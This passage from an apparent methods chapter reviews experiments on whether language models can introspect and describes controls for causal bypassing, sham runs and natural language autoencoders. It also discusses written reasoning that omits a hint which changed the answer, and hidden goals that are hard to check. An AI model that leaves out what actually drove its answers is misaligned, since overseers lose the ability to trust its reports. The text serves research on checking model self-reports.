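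*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) names a common weakness in experiments like this. In causal bypassing, a manipulation changes both the internal state and the report, but the report does not depend on the state. If researchers inject the concept of bread and the model says it is thinking about bread, the injection may simply have made it more likely to say "bread". If they train a model to take risks and it then calls itself a risk-taker, the training may have taught it that description separately, so that it would still call itself a risk-taker even if it lost its preference for risk.

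Researchers can control for other routes to a correct report by choosing a manipulation that could produce one only through the state itself. The all-caps pattern is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it has no obvious way of making a model say that it has received an injection. Morris and Plunkett therefore counted the answer to "did you receive one?" as good evidence, but not the naming of the concept. They later noted that even the first answer might arise by another route. One possible route is a general push towards saying yes, which other researchers have since reported in experiments of this kind.

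Causal bypassing also affects the hint test. A model's output may mention a hint because the hint is in the prompt, not because the model used it, so some of the reports counted in the 25% and 39% may be correct only by coincidence. Researchers could check this on questions where the hint made no difference to the answer. If the output reports using the hint just as often there, those reports are not evidence of what changed the model's answers.

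### Reporting one neuron

A single neuron allows a cleaner test than a concept, because researchers can read its exact value and replace it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report such values. If a neuron's value is normally 2.1 and the model reports 2.0, the model may be reading the neuron or inferring the value from the text. To tell which, the researchers set the neuron to 7. The model should then report about 7 if it reads the neuron, and still report 2.0 if it has been relying on the text.

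They count good reports of both natural and substituted values as introspection. They take good reports of natural values alone to indicate causal bypassing, and good reports of substituted values alone to suggest that the model only detects anomalies.

Ordinary training produced accurate reports of natural values. But reports of substituted values were no better than chance for neurons in late layers, except at the end of the text. They were much more accurate for some neurons in early layers, with correlations as high as 0.86. When the researchers also substituted random values during training and rewarded the model for reporting them, its reports of substituted values became far more accurate. Its reports of natural values also improved slightly, most of all on unfamiliar text such as Bengali, where guessing from the words would be least reliable.

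The skill did not extend to neurons or layers that were missing from the training. In the neuron experiments, the "report" was a number that a small added component read from the model's last layer, not a sentence. The result is strong evidence that a model can produce an accurate self-report without using the state it describes, but this kind of report is very different from a model explaining its reasoning.

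Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations, and used probes to measure the same four states. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and probes agreed, the reading before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. A rating matched its own probe better than the other three in 9 of 32 cases, compared with 8 expected by chance. Probes are imperfect measures of such states, but a paper that treats these ratings as measurements of a model's state before the question needs evidence beyond the ratings themselves.

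### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three tasks: describing which inputs activate a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, predicting how Llama's output would change after activation patching, and predicting how it would change if part of the prompt were removed. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods.

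They hypothesized that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it. The table gives some of their results for describing features, on scales with a maximum of 100. The first column measures how well descriptions of new features matched the reference labels. The second measures how well descriptions of whole activations, which were not in the training data, predicted where in a text those activations would be strong.

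| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations first translated into its own format | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The larger Llama described the small one less well than the small one described itself, which supports the hypothesis. But the earlier version did just as well as the model itself, and translating the activations closed much of the gap for the larger model. Explainers seem to benefit from having activations similar to the target's, and a model explaining itself is the extreme case of this. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target.

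They also kept an unchanged copy of the model as the one to be explained, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The trained copy is useful for describing the original, but its descriptions can be only as reliable as the methods that supplied the answers it was trained on. Automated feature labels, for example, can score well even on networks with random weights.

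### Masked introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) combined several controls in one study. Ferrara altered the activations of eight freely downloadable models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they processed ordinary benchmark questions. He then asked each model whether its computation had changed.

He used three controls. In sham runs, he asked the same question but altered nothing. In other runs, he made a random change, ideally one that disturbed the output as much as the real change did. In the third control, a separate copy of the model was given only the visible text and answered the same questions about the altered model, so any correct answers it gave could not have come from access to the altered activations.

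Sham runs matter because models have strong habits. Mistral-7B said that something had changed in 94.9% of the altered runs, which would look impressive without the 89.5% of sham runs in which it said the same. Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in either. Ferrara scores a model by

AUROC = P(altered run scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

for a randomly chosen altered run and sham run. For yes-or-no answers this equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, so Mistral gets 0.5 + (0.949 − 0.895)/2, or about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

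In the largest set of trials, with 11,216 pairs, the combined score was 0.5007. The ordinary models' answers didn't contain information about whether their activations had been altered, but two checks suggest that the test could have detected it. A probe distinguished altered from unaltered activations 95.8% of the time in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, so the information was available. A copy of Qwen trained to report such changes was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though its training hadn't included the changes used in the test.

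Qwen's stated confidence gave some information about whether a run had been altered. The model always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Ferrara considers this result established, although it was the largest of eight such results and he did not correct for having looked at all eight.

The most useful part of the paper for other authors is an appendix that lists the strongest claim each outcome supports. When results are mixed, authors should make the weakest claim whose conditions are fully met.

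| Outcome | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The trained model also fails, or the probe finds no trace of the change | The test may be too insensitive |
| Reports do no better than in sham runs, although both checks succeed | A limit on what these models can report about these changes, when asked in this way |
| Reports detect a change but can't identify what it removed better than the text-only observer | Sensitivity to disturbance, without demonstrated access to its content |
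| Reports succeed only when the change damages the output, or when the observer does as well | The model may be reacting to the damage or reading its own text |
| Reports detect and identify the change, beat every control, and still do so when the output barely changes | Evidence of reportability, consistent with real access to the state, but not evidence of consciousness |

Ferrara's results fall in the second row, where he writes that they don't justify claiming that a model lacks all introspective access. Yet in his abstract he reports "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect". In the conclusion, he also applies the tightest statistical limit, an advantage of less than 0.15 percentage points, to all eight models, but the 11,216 pairs behind it came only from Qwen and Mistral. The trials with all eight models produced 508 usable pairs, with scores from 0.42 to 0.53. Most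 of the tests altered only one layer, and all the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reported a more positive result a month later. It identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position in the text it names, even though the model had no earlier output to read. Both results could be right, since the earlier one concerns how often ordinary reports are correct and the later one concerns how a model produces a report.

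### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to train a separate program to translate activations into English. Fraser-Taliente and others at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed. The score is

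1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the reconstructions have an average error of 3 and predicting the mean gives an average error of 10, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that this score can't show that an explanation is correct. The paper divides a description into an identifying clause, which indicates which activation it is, and a characterizing clause, which describes what the activation does. In its example, a description might state that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that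 the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score.

They contrast this with a test by Lindsey and colleagues. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to activate a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers had been wrong about what the feature did, the experiment could have shown it.

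The argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment, but some of Anthropic's measurements fit it. Removing false claims about the input text from the descriptions affected the reconstruction more when the claims were close to the truth than when they were wildly false, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, so the reward was not making the descriptions more truthful. Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterizing part, because it is insensitive only to whether that part is true. As they admit earlier, altering that part can change the reconstruction, and it did when Anthropic's researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

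Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that those checks are hardest in the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals, where nobody knows the right answer for a real model. They propose that authors print the identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, test a sample of the characterizing clauses by intervention, and publish the error rate for claims that can be checked. Researchers could also edit a characterizing clause, reconstruct the activation from each version, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the clause.

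### Three reports of one result

In the last round of the invented addition study, the researchers add a hint with a wrong answer to the prompts for 400 sums. The model gives the hinted answer for 120 of them, and its written steps mention the hint in 36 of those 120. In 200 other sums without hints, the researchers change a carry in the written steps, and the final answer changes to match in 164. When they ask the model how it added, it describes carrying.

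Suppose researchers edit the carried digit in a model's written addition and find that the answer usually changes. When prompted afterward to explain its method, the model also describes carrying. The report "The model adds by carrying, as its written steps and its own account confirm" would go beyond this evidence. The edits show that the written carry usually affects the answer, but not how the model adds the digits in each column. The model's account can't confirm the method either, because the experiment didn't control for causal bypassing, in which a self-report is produced without depending on the process it describes.

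A second version is "The model's written reasoning is 30% faithful." The figure is correct for one kind of hint, but this wording presents it as a property of the model and leaves out the other test, in which the answer followed the text 82% of the time.

The evidence would support a longer report, which includes one more check:

> We added a wrong answer as a hint to the prompts for 400 sums. The model gave that answer for 120 of them, and its written steps mentioned the hint in 36 of those cases (30%). When we asked again without the hint, the model gave the same wrong answer only twice. In a separate test, we changed a written carry in 200 sums, and the final answer changed to match in 164 (82%). In the remaining 36 sums, the model may have ignored the change or corrected it. The written steps therefore usually affect the answer, but they often leave out a hint that changed it. We did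 not test hints that are too complicated to use without writing. When we asked the model how it had added, it described carrying, but we have not tested whether that description depends on its internal computation.
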